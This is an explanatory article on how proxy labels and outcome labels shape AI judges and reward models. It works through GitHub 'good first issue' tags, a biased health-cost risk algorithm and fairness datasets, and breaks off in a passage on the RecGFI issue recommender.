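# Proxy labels and outcome labels in the training of AI judges

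## What a training label records, and what it stands in for

Many AI systems evaluate things: they sort bug reports, flag abusive comments or score a chatbot's answers. Developers build such a system, called a *judge* here, by collecting many items, pairing each with a recorded answer (its *label*) and adjusting the system until its output matches the labels. The *target* is the quality or event that they want the judge to be right about, and often nobody can observe it directly. For example, a hospital looking for the patients in greatest need has bills and test results, and a firm looking for good employees has its managers' reviews. A *proxy label* records something else in place of the target. An *outcome label* comes from an event that happened after someone judged or used the item, such as a borrower repaying a loan.

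On GitHub, a site that hosts much of the world's open-source code, an issue is a public report of a bug or a request for a change. Whoever fixes it submits the code as a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge into the software. Suppose an issue reports that a library crashes on an empty file, and someone wants to train a judge to pick out issues a newcomer could handle. The issue might have three labels on record.

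A maintainer may have tagged a GitHub issue "good first issue". GitHub's *Label reference*, which explains the tags on its own documentation project, describes issues with this tag as problems "we think are ideal for beginners". A rater may have scored the issue as easy. OpenAI had professional developers screen SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests coding models on real GitHub issues. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* ask how long the fix would take an experienced engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. The shortest option is under 15 minutes, and 196 of the 500 issues in the final set fall there, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Or a newcomer may have resolved the issue, in which case the project's history contains a merged pull request from a first-time contributor.

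These labels measure different things. The maintainer usually writes the tag before anyone has tried the fix. OpenAI's raters could see the accepted solution and estimated how long an experienced engineer would take, which is a poor guide to how long a beginner would take. The newcomer's success depends on the difficulty of the bug, but also on whether a newcomer found it, had time to work on it and got a reply from a reviewer. The labels also diverge in practice. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) cites earlier work in which newcomers left many tagged issues unresolved, and Epoch AI, a research institute, reports that the evaluation group METR found the SWE-bench time estimates too optimistic.

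### How a judge learns from labels

Write $X$ for the features of an item (for the issue, its text, its length, the files it mentions), $Y$ for the recorded label and $Y^*$ for the target. The judge is a function $f$ that turns $X$ into a prediction. A loss function $\ell$ gives a number for how far the prediction lies from the label, and the training algorithm searches for the version of $f$ with the smallest average loss over $n$ items:

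$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(X_i),\, Y_i\big)$$

The formula does not include $Y^*$. If maintainers tend to tag clearly written issues, whether or not they are easy, then a judge that picks out clearly written issues can have a lower loss than one that picks out easy issues, and training will favour it. Developers usually check the judge by measuring its accuracy on held-out labelled items, but this also measures accuracy against $Y$, not $Y^*$.

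*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into two steps to show the gap between the label and the target. A *measurement model* is the developers' hypothesis about the target $Y^*$, built from recorded data. A *prediction model* then learns to predict this hypothesized target from the features. Held-out data can show whether the prediction model works, but not whether the measurement model does, because no one has observed $Y^*$. The measurement model therefore has to rest on assumptions and indirect support, such as agreement with several other proxies. A team that trains directly on the proxy $Y$ also has a measurement model, because it has assumed that $Y$ and $Y^*$ are the same thing, usually without writing this down.

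The paper recommends the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that Chouldechova and others devised, in which the reader imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and considers what concerns would remain. A perfect predictor of the "good first issue" tag would show a newcomer exactly which issues the maintainers will tag, but the maintainers might still misjudge what a newcomer finds easy.

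Developers often know this and use a proxy anyway, because it is what they have. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they had chosen what to predict. The interviewees worked from the data at hand and weighed validity against simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources required. They regularly swapped one candidate label for another when the first failed a criterion, for instance when a model could not predict it well. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but it is a reason to be cautious about accuracy figures, since a label may have been chosen partly because it was easy to predict.

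### Tags, ratings and events

A label can be both a proxy and an outcome, because "proxy" describes how the label relates to the target and "outcome" describes how the label came about. Re-arrest, for example, is an outcome label because it is an event that courts record after releasing a defendant. If the court cares about re-offending, re-arrest is also only a proxy, because some offences never lead to an arrest.

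Whether an event counts as the outcome of interest depends on the purpose. A merged change is the outcome of interest for a team that wants to know if a test suite predicts which changes maintainers accept. If the team wants software that works, the same merge shows only that a maintainer found the code good enough at the time, and the bug it was meant to fix may return within a week. SWE-bench uses merged changes as the standard for judging new solutions, which pass if they satisfy the tests that came with the original fix. OpenAI warned its raters that those tests had been written with one particular solution in mind and might fail other valid ones.

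The word "outcome" also has a narrower technical use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes an "outcome reward model" as one that predicts whether a worked solution ends in a correct final answer. The "outcome" here is the final answer in the text, not what a user later did with it.

It helps to ask of any label what somebody actually did to produce it.

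| Kind of label | How it comes about | For the example issue | What else can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Someone declares the item to belong to a category | The maintainer marks it "good first issue" | The wish to attract volunteers; the habits of the project |
| Rating | Someone answers a set question about the item | The rater estimates a fix of under 15 minutes | The wording of the question; time pressure; what the rater could see |
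| Event | Something happens and leaves a record | A newcomer's fix enters the software | Whether anyone tried; whether the record caught it |

Some proxy labels look like outcome labels. An employee's performance review arrives after a year of work, but it is a manager's rating of that work. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) describe a company that trains a hiring model to predict review scores from CVs, then checks the model for fairness against those same scores. They cite earlier research showing that reviews are often discriminatory, so the model can pass the check and still inherit the discrimination. They found this kind of proxy problem in 69% of the standard fairness datasets they examined.

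### A causal framework for proxy labels

The 2023 paper by Guerdan and colleagues maps these relations for decision-making in a causal diagram with five elements: the recorded features $X$; context $Z$ that a person can see and the model cannot; the decision $D$, which may combine a human choice with an algorithm's prediction; the target $Y^*$; and the proxy $Y$. A doctor, for example, might use both medical records ($X$) and a live test result ($Z$), while the algorithm has only the records. The decision can then move the target and the proxy in opposite directions. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme may improve the patient's health (the target) but raise the cost of care (the proxy).

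The paper leaves the direction of some arrows open. A patient's history can contribute to a disease, but an existing disease can also cause what the history contains.

They use "target variable bias" as the collective name for five ways in which such a system can yield misleading labels:

- *Outcome measurement error*: the proxy differs systematically from the target, as arrests differ from offences.
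- *Intervention effects*: past decisions changed the outcome. A school tutors a struggling pupil, the pupil passes, and the data make similar pupils look safe without tutoring.
- *Selective labels*: the outcome is on record only where someone took a certain decision. No court learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have been re-arrested.
- *Selection bias*: features or unrecorded context shaped the past decisions, so the outcome data contain too many of some people and too few of others.
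- *Confounding*: something unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome, and the standard methods of causal inference then cannot fully undo the damage.

How many of these five problems matter depends on whether the decision can alter the target. A meal's nutritional content stays the same whatever anyone guesses about it. For targets like this, which the paper calls decision-independent, only measurement error is a concern. Loan defaults, school results and the course of an illness are decision-dependent, so all five problems can apply.

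For the software issue, the time an experienced engineer would need is roughly a fixed property of the bug, but whether a newcomer resolves it is not, because the tag can attract newcomers. GitHub's *Encouraging helpful contributions to your project with labels* tells maintainers that adding the tag makes the site more likely to show the issue to users. Replacing ratings with recorded events therefore gets a team closer to what it wants to know but introduces four sources of bias that the ratings did not have, and a similar trade-off arises wherever outcome labels are available.

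Researchers have mostly studied the simplest case. By Guerdan and colleagues' count, 66 of 72 experiments on people deciding with the help of a model treated proxy and target as identical, gave the person and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions had no effect on outcomes. Their framework covers models that predict something to support a human decision, and it excludes text generation and reinforcement learning. A model that predicts raters' verdicts on chatbot answers fits reasonably well into the decision-independent case, where decisions do not affect outcomes, but they did not analyse the later use of its scores to train the chatbot.

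### Two hard cases: toxicity and disease

The notation assumes that there is a true value, $Y^*$, that the label can get wrong. This is not obvious for toxicity, since whether a comment is toxic may be entirely a matter of judgement.

Suppose the owners of a forum want to know how their own members would judge a comment. Ratings from a random sample of members measure this directly, limited mainly by the size of the sample and by lapses of attention. Ratings from hired strangers would be a proxy. If the owners instead want to know which comments drive people away, every rating is a proxy, whoever gives it. The definitions of proxy and outcome labels apply only once somebody has decided whose judgement counts and how to combine the judgements. Gordon and others built a system that requires developers to make that choice openly, by naming the groups of raters who sit on a "jury" and giving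 each group a weight.

Even a single rater may find more than one answer reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare forced-choice questions, where the rater must pick "yes" or "no", with response sets, where the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable, including both. A forced-choice "yes" looks the same whether the rater was certain or found either answer defensible. In a test with five commercial language models rating toxicity, the usual method of checking models against forced-choice labels selected one that performed 34% worse than the model selected by a method that allowed for the ambiguity. This result comes from a single dataset, but such ambiguity is common in rating tasks.

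Even when there is a fact independent of the label, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, a label that measures the right quantity can be systematically wrong. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) give the example of the pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. Earlier clinical research found that it missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Li and colleagues call this label measurement bias and distinguish it from a "construct gap", where the label measures something else, such as the cost of care instead of the need for it. They also point out that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because the bias exists only relative to a named target.

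In much of medicine, the label for a fact is itself a rating. Li and colleagues note that radiology frequently has no unique gold standard, so a model may learn from what radiologists wrote about a scan. Such labels differ from toxicity ratings in what disagreement means. If two radiologists disagree about whether a tumour is present, at least one of them is wrong, and later evidence may show which. Two forum members who disagree about a comment may both be right about how it strikes them, and a good judge of toxicity should perhaps report the split.

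### Reward models, language-model judges and RLHF

A *reward model* is a judge that gives a score to a chatbot's answer. Its training data are usually pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for which answer was better. People often supply that label, but *RewardBench 2* (2025) notes that automated signals and other language models can supply it as well. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The standard method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, takes the probability that a rater prefers $y_c$ to be $\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and minimises

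$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer is two points ahead and 2.13 when it is two points behind. It depends only on the difference between the scores, and the rater's choice alone determines which answer should score higher. As *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains, a higher score therefore means only that the raters who produced the data would be more likely to prefer that answer.

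A *language-model judge* does similar work through ordinary text. Someone gives a general-purpose language model the answers and instructions on what to look for, then asks for a verdict on properties such as helpfulness or relevance. The two tools overlap. *GRAM* (2025) describes reward models that are themselves language models, which receive a prompt and two answers and write out a label for the better one. Evaluators usually check a language-model judge by having several people rate the same items, merging those ratings into one "gold" label per item, and counting how often the judge agrees with it. This measures agreement with raters, so human ratings take the place of $Y$ even when nobody trained the judge on them.

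*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is the procedure that uses such scores to shape a chatbot's behaviour. In Lambert's description, developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally let the language model generate answers while an algorithm adjusts it towards those with high scores. He calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". The labels are people's choices between two texts, often made under time pressure and without seeing what a user would do with the advice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

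## How errors in a proxy label pass into a trained judge

Given enough data, a trained judge predicts how often items of a certain kind receive a certain label. If some labels are wrong, the effect on the judge depends mostly on which items are mislabeled. The judge can average out mistakes that are equally likely on every item, but it learns mistakes that depend on an item's features just as it learns any other pattern in the labels.

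### Random errors

Suppose the target $Y^*$ is 1 if a newcomer could handle an issue and 0 otherwise, and the label $Y$ is meant to record this. Write $p(x)$ for the true chance that $Y^*=1$ for an issue with features $x$. Suppose also that the person labelling the issues gets a fraction $e$ of them wrong, and that every issue carries the same risk. An issue can receive the label 1 because it is suitable and the labeller was right, or because it is unsuitable and the labeller was wrong:

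$$P(Y=1\mid x)=(1-e)\,p(x)+e\,(1-p(x))=e+(1-2e)\,p(x)$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, a higher true chance gives a higher chance of the label. With $e=0.2$, true chances of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.74 and 0.38. The judge still ranks the two kinds of issue correctly and puts each on the correct side of 0.5. But its probabilities are too close to 0.5, so a team that acted only on scores above 0.8 would wrongly pass over the first kind. If the team knows $e$, it can recover the true chance by subtracting $e$ from the judge's output and dividing by $1-2e$.

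Random errors slow learning. They have shrunk the gap between the two kinds of issue from 0.60 to 0.36, and telling the two apart with the same confidence takes about four times as many labels. Extra raters also help. If three raters each err independently on 20% of items, their majority vote errs on about 10%.

### Systematic errors

Suppose a project's maintainers never tag an issue that is unsuitable for newcomers but overlook some suitable ones. They tag 50% of the suitable issues with terse reports and 90% of the suitable issues with detailed reports. If 60% of the terse issues are suitable and only 40% of the detailed ones are, the chance of a tag is $0.6\times0.5=0.30$ for a terse issue and $0.4\times0.9=0.36$ for a detailed one. A judge that has learned the tags perfectly will send newcomers to the detailed issues, which are less often suitable. The order reverses whenever the ratio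 between the rates at which suitable issues are tagged (here 1.8) is larger than the ratio between the true rates of suitability (here 1.5).

Researchers often assume that the errors in real data run in only one direction. Fogliato and others did so in work on predicting re-offending, which Fawkes and colleagues reproduce. They assumed that every recorded re-offence was real and that all the error came from people who re-offended without getting caught. If the chance of getting caught varies between neighbourhoods, the arithmetic is the same as for the terse and detailed issues.

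Collecting more labels of the same kind does not correct this error. With 100 issues of each kind, the terse issues would correctly rank ahead by chance in about one sample in five. With 1,000 of each kind, this would happen in about two samples in a thousand, so the larger dataset makes the wrong answer almost certain. Adding raters does not help if they share the habit that causes the error. Li and colleagues point out that the usual methods for combining labels from unreliable raters assume restricted kinds of noise, such as random mistakes, and so do not account for biases that many people share.

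A test set labeled the same way hides the problem and can give a better judge a worse score. We can compare the judge that learned the tags with one that predicts the true chances by measuring the mean squared error of each (lower is better) on equal numbers of terse and detailed issues.

| Judge | Scores for terse and detailed issues | Error against the tags | Error against actual suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
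| Learned the tags | 0.30 and 0.36 | 0.220 | 0.286 |
| Knows the true chances | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.266 | 0.240 |

A team that chose between them by test error would choose the wrong one.

Fawkes and colleagues calculated how much unseen errors could change the result of a fairness check that relies on recorded labels. For one model trained on an income dataset to have equal error rates across groups, they assumed that up to 5% of the labels could be wrong and up to 5% of the population could be missing from the data. Under those assumptions, the disparity could be as large as the measure allows. The true disparity may be far smaller, but the check cannot rule out this worst case. Measures that compare only how often each group gets a positive prediction were less affected because they don't use the labels.

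### What selection adds

Teams often use a judge to pick out the few items at the top of a ranking, and there the proxy overstates the target even if it is right on average. Suppose the proxy score $S$ and the target $T$ are both standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a correlation of 0.6. Then

$$T=0.6\,S+0.8\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal variable unrelated to $S$. The highest proxy score among 100 items is about 2.5 on average. The expected target value of that item is $0.6\times2.5$, or about 1.5. If the team could have chosen by the target directly, it would have got an item worth about 2.5.

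Choosing by the proxy still helped, because a random item is worth 0 on average. But the proxy overstates the chosen item's value by one standard deviation, and a test on random items would not reveal this. The overstatement grows as selection gets stricter. The best of 10,000 items scores about 3.9 on the proxy and about 2.3 on the target.

This happens with purely random errors as well, because an item can reach the top partly by luck. Training a judge on many labels averages out much of that luck, leaving mainly the systematic errors, so the top of its ranking fills with the kinds of item that tend to be labelled too highly. The calculation also assumes that the correlation of 0.6 holds among the very best items, which is often hard to check because there are few of them. Training a chatbot to raise a reward model's score is a stronger form of the same selection, because the chatbot can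 produce new answers that score well on the proxy.

### Health costs and health needs

The standard real case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). These programmes give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm takes a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but excluding race, and predicts the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Spending was a proxy label for need, because the health systems wanted to find the patients who most needed care.

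The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They also had the patients' claims and health records, so they could compare each score with the patient's later costs and how sick the patient was. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

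The algorithm predicted its label, cost, well for both Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. But it did not work well as a measure of health, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses could be biased, because a patient has to see a doctor to get one, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia in Black patients at equal scores.

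The gap arose because less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues looked to other explanations from earlier research, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, and distrust or discrimination in dealings with doctors. Their data do not separate these causes. Whatever the mix, a model that predicts spending accurately will underrate the needs of Black patients, even if race is not one of its inputs.

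To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models by the same method on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the other third. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top-scoring 3% under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was worse at predicting spending. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model's top 3%.

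The paper's better-known finding, that the share of Black patients getting extra help would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that used no new label. The researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The result measures how large the gap was at the threshold. The change from 14.1% to 26.7% is the better guide to what a new label can do.

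Optum, which sells the algorithm, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of data besides cost to select patients, as Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. In the study, doctors at the hospital saw more than the score before deciding whom to enrol, and 19.2% of the patients in the programme were Black. In simulations, that share was 18.3% when patients with similar scores were enrolled at random, and 29.2% when those with the most predicted chronic conditions were enrolled. The doctors' extra information therefore made little difference at this hospital, although it may have made more elsewhere.

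The manufacturer also confirmed the bias on national data for more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The new label reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, though HealthExec reports 84%.

### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

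A team that cannot change its label can still choose the features. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that when the label is a proxy, including every available feature can produce a worse model than leaving some out. The usual advice to include everything assumes that the training algorithm will ignore whatever does not help.

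Let $W$ be a feature that the team might add to the existing features $X$. The simple judge predicts the average label for items with the same $X$. The complex judge, written $\hat f$ here, predicts the average label for items with the same $X$ and the same $W$. Their proof amounts to splitting the difference between the two judges' mean squared errors, measured against the target, into two terms:

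$$\text{error}_{\text{complex}}-\text{error}_{\text{simple}}=E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat f\mid X)\big]-2\,E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat f,Y^*\mid X)\big]$$

The first term measures how much $W$ spreads out the predictions for items that are otherwise alike. That spread adds to the error unless it follows the target, and the second term measures how much it does. If the covariance is zero or negative, the simple judge is at least as accurate, and it is strictly better if $W$ changes the predictions at all. More generally, dropping $W$ helps whenever the average covariance is less than half the average variance.

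If the label is the target, the covariance equals the variance, so the difference is negative and $W$ can only help. The same is true if the label equals the target plus independent noise, so the usual advice is sound for errors of this kind.

A simpler test works when the prediction depends linearly on $W$. The team checks whether, among items with the same $X$, $W$ goes up with the label but down with the target, or the reverse. If so, the team should drop $W$.

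The paper's main example is predicting crime from arrests. A person who lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood has probably offended less than someone with the same number of past arrests who lives in a less policed one, because heavy policing leads to more arrests per offence. That person will probably also offend less in future, but the same policing makes a future arrest more likely. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, adding it to the model improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime.

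Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. They trained two models on real re-arrests. One used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since no one has a record of all offences, the researchers simulated future offending under a range of assumptions about how it varied with location. The model without location predicted offences better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than others of the same age and record, while the model with location did better if they were sufficiently more likely to. No one can tell from the arrest data which assumption is true, so deciding whether to include location requires outside knowledge of how policing works.

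Their second test used the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in synthetic form to protect patients' privacy. It compared two models that predicted cost. One used 150 features, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and it selected more Black patients, however many places the programme had. The team could check this because the data included a measure of the target. Most applications lack one, but the team suggests that true labels for a small subset might be enough to guide the choice of features.

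### When more labels make matters worse

Teams also try to correct a biased judge by collecting more data, particularly about the group it serves badly. Because labels are expensive, teams may use *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses the next items for people to label. Some versions choose items the current model is unsure about. Others also try to narrow the performance gap between groups. Li and colleagues tested five such strategies, including random choice as a baseline, on labels whose errors differed between groups.

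Their first dataset comes from the 1994 US census and records whether a person earned more than $50,000. About a third of the men and about a tenth of the women did. The target was an imagined quality such as economic contribution, which income measures imperfectly. The researchers simulated it by changing women's labels from negative to positive until the rates for men and women matched. They then trained models on the original income labels, starting with ten people and adding one at a time up to a limit of 200 labels.

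Measured against the recorded income labels, the model was more accurate for women than for men, and the gap narrowed as the labels came in. Measured against the simulated target, it was less accurate for women, and the gap widened. The two measures can disagree because so few women have a positive recorded label. A model that answers "no" for every woman is right about 90% of the time on the recorded labels but only about two thirds of the time on the simulated target. A method that uses accuracy on the recorded labels to find the worse-served group will therefore select men.

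The second dataset contained 1,471 Twitter posts, which 170 online workers had rated as offensive or not. Earlier research had found that raters were more likely to mark posts in African American English as offensive. For each post, Li and colleagues used the label from whichever of its roughly ten raters had the largest disparity between dialects. They used older majority-vote labels, from people instructed to consider context, as the standard of truth. As the model received more of the biased labels, the gap in its accuracy between dialects shrank towards zero when measured against those labels, but grew when measured against the majority-vote labels.

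Comparing the strategies on the recorded labels was also misleading. In both datasets, choosing the items the model was least sure about appeared fairest of the five strategies when measured on the recorded labels, but was the least fair when measured against the target.

Li and colleagues chose a setting that would bring the problem out. The first target is simulated, and the second dataset uses the most biased rater available for each post. The damage is also in the gap between groups, which can widen while overall accuracy improves. The result requires that label errors differ between groups and that the new labels carry the same errors as the old ones. Li and colleagues do not conclude that collecting data is useless, and they did not test new labels from a less biased source.

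Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, directly compared the effects of wrong labels and missing data. They used seven datasets common in fairness research, five of tabular data and two of medical images. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, and in others they changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged and measured the gap between groups in the share of actual positives that the model identified.

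The results for four of the datasets show the range. The last column shows how well a model can guess a person's group from the other features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset and groups | Gap, original data | Gap, 20% of positives flipped | Gap, all positives flipped | Gap, group removed | How well features reveal the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, men and women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
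| Chest X-rays, men and women | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.998 |
| Re-offending, white and Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Employment, white people and others | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

For census income, flipping a fifth of women's positive labels did as much harm as removing women from the training data. Across the datasets, removing the group usually changed little. Ceccon and colleagues argue that when a fifth of the labels are flipped, it may be preferable to leave the group out. Their averages favor leaving it out in six of eight comparisons, but in most of these the difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. It is safer to conclude that including people with biased labels often brought them no measurable benefit. The test data were also "unbiased" only in the sense that the researchers had not altered them, so the re-offending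 labels, for instance, were still a proxy.

The last column helps explain why the harm varies so much. A judge can learn that one group's labels are too low only if the features reveal who belongs to that group. Chest X-rays reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly, so the model learned to miss illness in women specifically. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing features from the census data one by one, flipped labels widened the gap less. In the employment data, where the features reveal little about ethnicity, the gap stayed small partly because the model got worse for everyone. The flipped labels also lowered the share of true positives that the model found among white people.

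## Maintainers' "good first issue" tags and the issues newcomers resolve

The previous section used invented figures for terse and detailed issues, but GitHub has real data of the same kind. For many resolved issues, the project's history shows both whether a maintainer tagged the issue for newcomers and who wrote the fix, so researchers can compare the two labels on the same issues. Several teams have also used one label or the other to train recommenders, which are judges that pick issues for newcomers to try.

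The target is still whether a newcomer could resolve the issue. Maintainers rarely use the tag. *Recommending Good First Issues in GitHub OSS Projects* (Xiao, He et al., 2022) selected the 100 projects with the most tagged issues from almost 26,000. Even in those projects, only 27,445 of 1,417,497 issues (1.9%) had such a tag. The paper also reports that only 46 of the 105 popular projects sampled in *An Initial Exploration of the "Good First Issue" Label for Newcomer Developers* (Alderliesten and Zaidman, 2021) used the tag at all.

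### What maintainers mean by the tag

GitHub's *Browse good first issues to start contributing to open source* (2020) offers these issues to people who "need to start with something simple". Maintainers often have more specific criteria. In *Characterizing and Predicting Good First Issues*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict the tag, then posted comments under new issues suggesting that the maintainers add it. Some maintainers explained their projects' rules in reply. Oppia uses the tag only if the solution is known or there are well-documented examples to follow, so its maintainer declined to tag a bug whose cause nobody had found yet. A Joplin maintainer refused because the specification was unfinished and the work required knowing the code fairly well. A JabRef developer wrote that a project should not have too many such issues, and that describing one well enough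 for a newcomer is hard work.

Projects also differ in whom they count as a newcomer. Bitcoin Core, for example, warns that its good first issues are not meant for people new to software development (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Personalized First Issue Recommender for Newcomers in Open Source Projects*).

An easy issue may be untagged because the maintainer hasn't had time to describe it properly or thinks the project already has enough tagged issues.

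Maintainers may also use the tag to show that they are willing to mentor. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?*, studied the discussions on 48,402 closed issues with such tags. They defined experts as the top 20% of a project's contributors by number of commits (recorded changes to the code) in the past year. Experts took part in nearly 70% of the issues, though a typical issue had one expert who wrote two comments. Half of the experts' replies to newcomers came within 8.5 hours.

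Newcomers were more likely to succeed on issues where an expert took part, but less likely to stay with the project. Neither correlation shows what effect the help had, since experts may reply more readily to newcomers who already seem close to a fix. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* cites this work as evidence that mentoring is "the key driver of newcomer success", but a correlation can't support a claim that strong.

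If maintainers tag issues partly because they are ready to help with them, a recommender that picks untagged issues with similar text won't account for that readiness. A newcomer who follows its recommendation may find an easy bug but nobody to answer questions.

Maintainers also change how much they tag for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The *Longitudinal Analysis* describes two projects that were fighting spam. The video downloader yt-dlp tagged far fewer issues after it added anti-spam protections in August 2024. The game engine Godot tagged no issues for 17 months, during which it tightened its contribution guidelines against spam. A judge trained on Godot's tags from those months would learn to rate every issue as unsuitable for newcomers.

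### Which label the recommenders learn from

Teams that built recommenders chose different labels. Stanik, Montgomery and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple NLP-based Approach to Support Onboarding and Retention*, based theirs on the issues that contributors had resolved. They collected about 225,000 issues from three large projects (Qt, Eclipse and LibreOffice) and trained models to recognise, from the title and description, the first issue each contributor had resolved. They also tried using each contributor's first five and first ten resolved issues.

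Stanik and colleagues then trained models on a narrower label: issues resolved by newcomers who later became active developers. To count as active, a contributor had to resolve at least the project's median number of issues each month for six months in a row. In Eclipse, 450 of 3,020 newcomers did so. A tag can correctly identify easy issues and still be a poor predictor of which issues lead newcomers to stay. They added the narrower label because earlier research on a similar tag at Mozilla had found that developers who began with a tagged bug were less likely to become long-term contributors.

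GitHub's *How we built the good first issues feature* describes a first version, launched in May 2019, that recommended issues with any of about 300 tag names that meant "good first issue" or "documentation". Only about 40% of the repositories that GitHub recommended had such an issue. To cover more, GitHub trained a classifier on issue titles and descriptions. Its positive examples were the tagged issues, issues closed by someone who had never contributed to the repository before, and issues closed by a change to a few lines in a single file. Every other issue was a negative example. With the classifier, GitHub could recommend issues in about 70% of the repositories.

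Pooling these labels gave GitHub more examples, but the model cannot separate what maintainers consider easy from what newcomers fix. The size of a change is also a doubtful measure of ease, because a problem with a one-line fix can take days to diagnose. The negative examples have the one-sided error described in the previous section. If a regular contributor resolves a suitable but untagged issue with a longer change, the classifier learns that the issue was unsuitable. GitHub accepted this because it preferred missing some good issues to filling the feed with bad ones. It also ranks tagged issues above those found only by the classifier, so the maintainer's opinion usually takes precedence.

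Huang and colleagues used the tag alone. Their data cover ten projects with 74,780 issues, of which 1,657 had a tag for newcomers. They measured their model by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one:

$$\text{AUC}=P\big(f(X_{+})>f(X_{-})\big)$$

Ties count as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The median score across projects was 0.88. In a typical project, someone who read the top 5% of the ranking would find 42% of the tagged issues.

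That AUC may be too high because the comment features covered only comments posted before the tag for tagged issues, but all comments for untagged ones. Tagged issues would therefore tend to have fewer and shorter comments even if the discussions were identical, and comment features were among those that differed most between the two groups. The model would not have this clue on a new issue, where nobody knows yet whether a tag will come.

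RecGFI, the system that Xiao, He and colleagues built, uses resolutions again, with an adjustable definition of a newcomer.

| Recommender | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---|---|
| Stanik and colleagues, 2018 | One of the first 1, 5 or 10 issues that its resolver fixed in the project | Any other resolved issue |
| GitHub, 2020 | One of about 300 tags, or closed by a first-time contributor, or closed by a tiny change | Any other issue |
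| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | A tag for newcomers | Any other issue from the period when the project used such tags |
| RecGFI, 2022 | The resolver had at most $k$ earlier commits in the project | The resolver had more than $k$ |

### How RecGFI learns from resolved issues

Xiao and colleagues first had to identify who had resolved each issue, which GitHub does not always record. They kept only issues that a commit or pull request had closed through GitHub's linking convention, in which the developer writes a word such as "closes" followed by the issue number. This left 53,510 of the 1.4 million issues.

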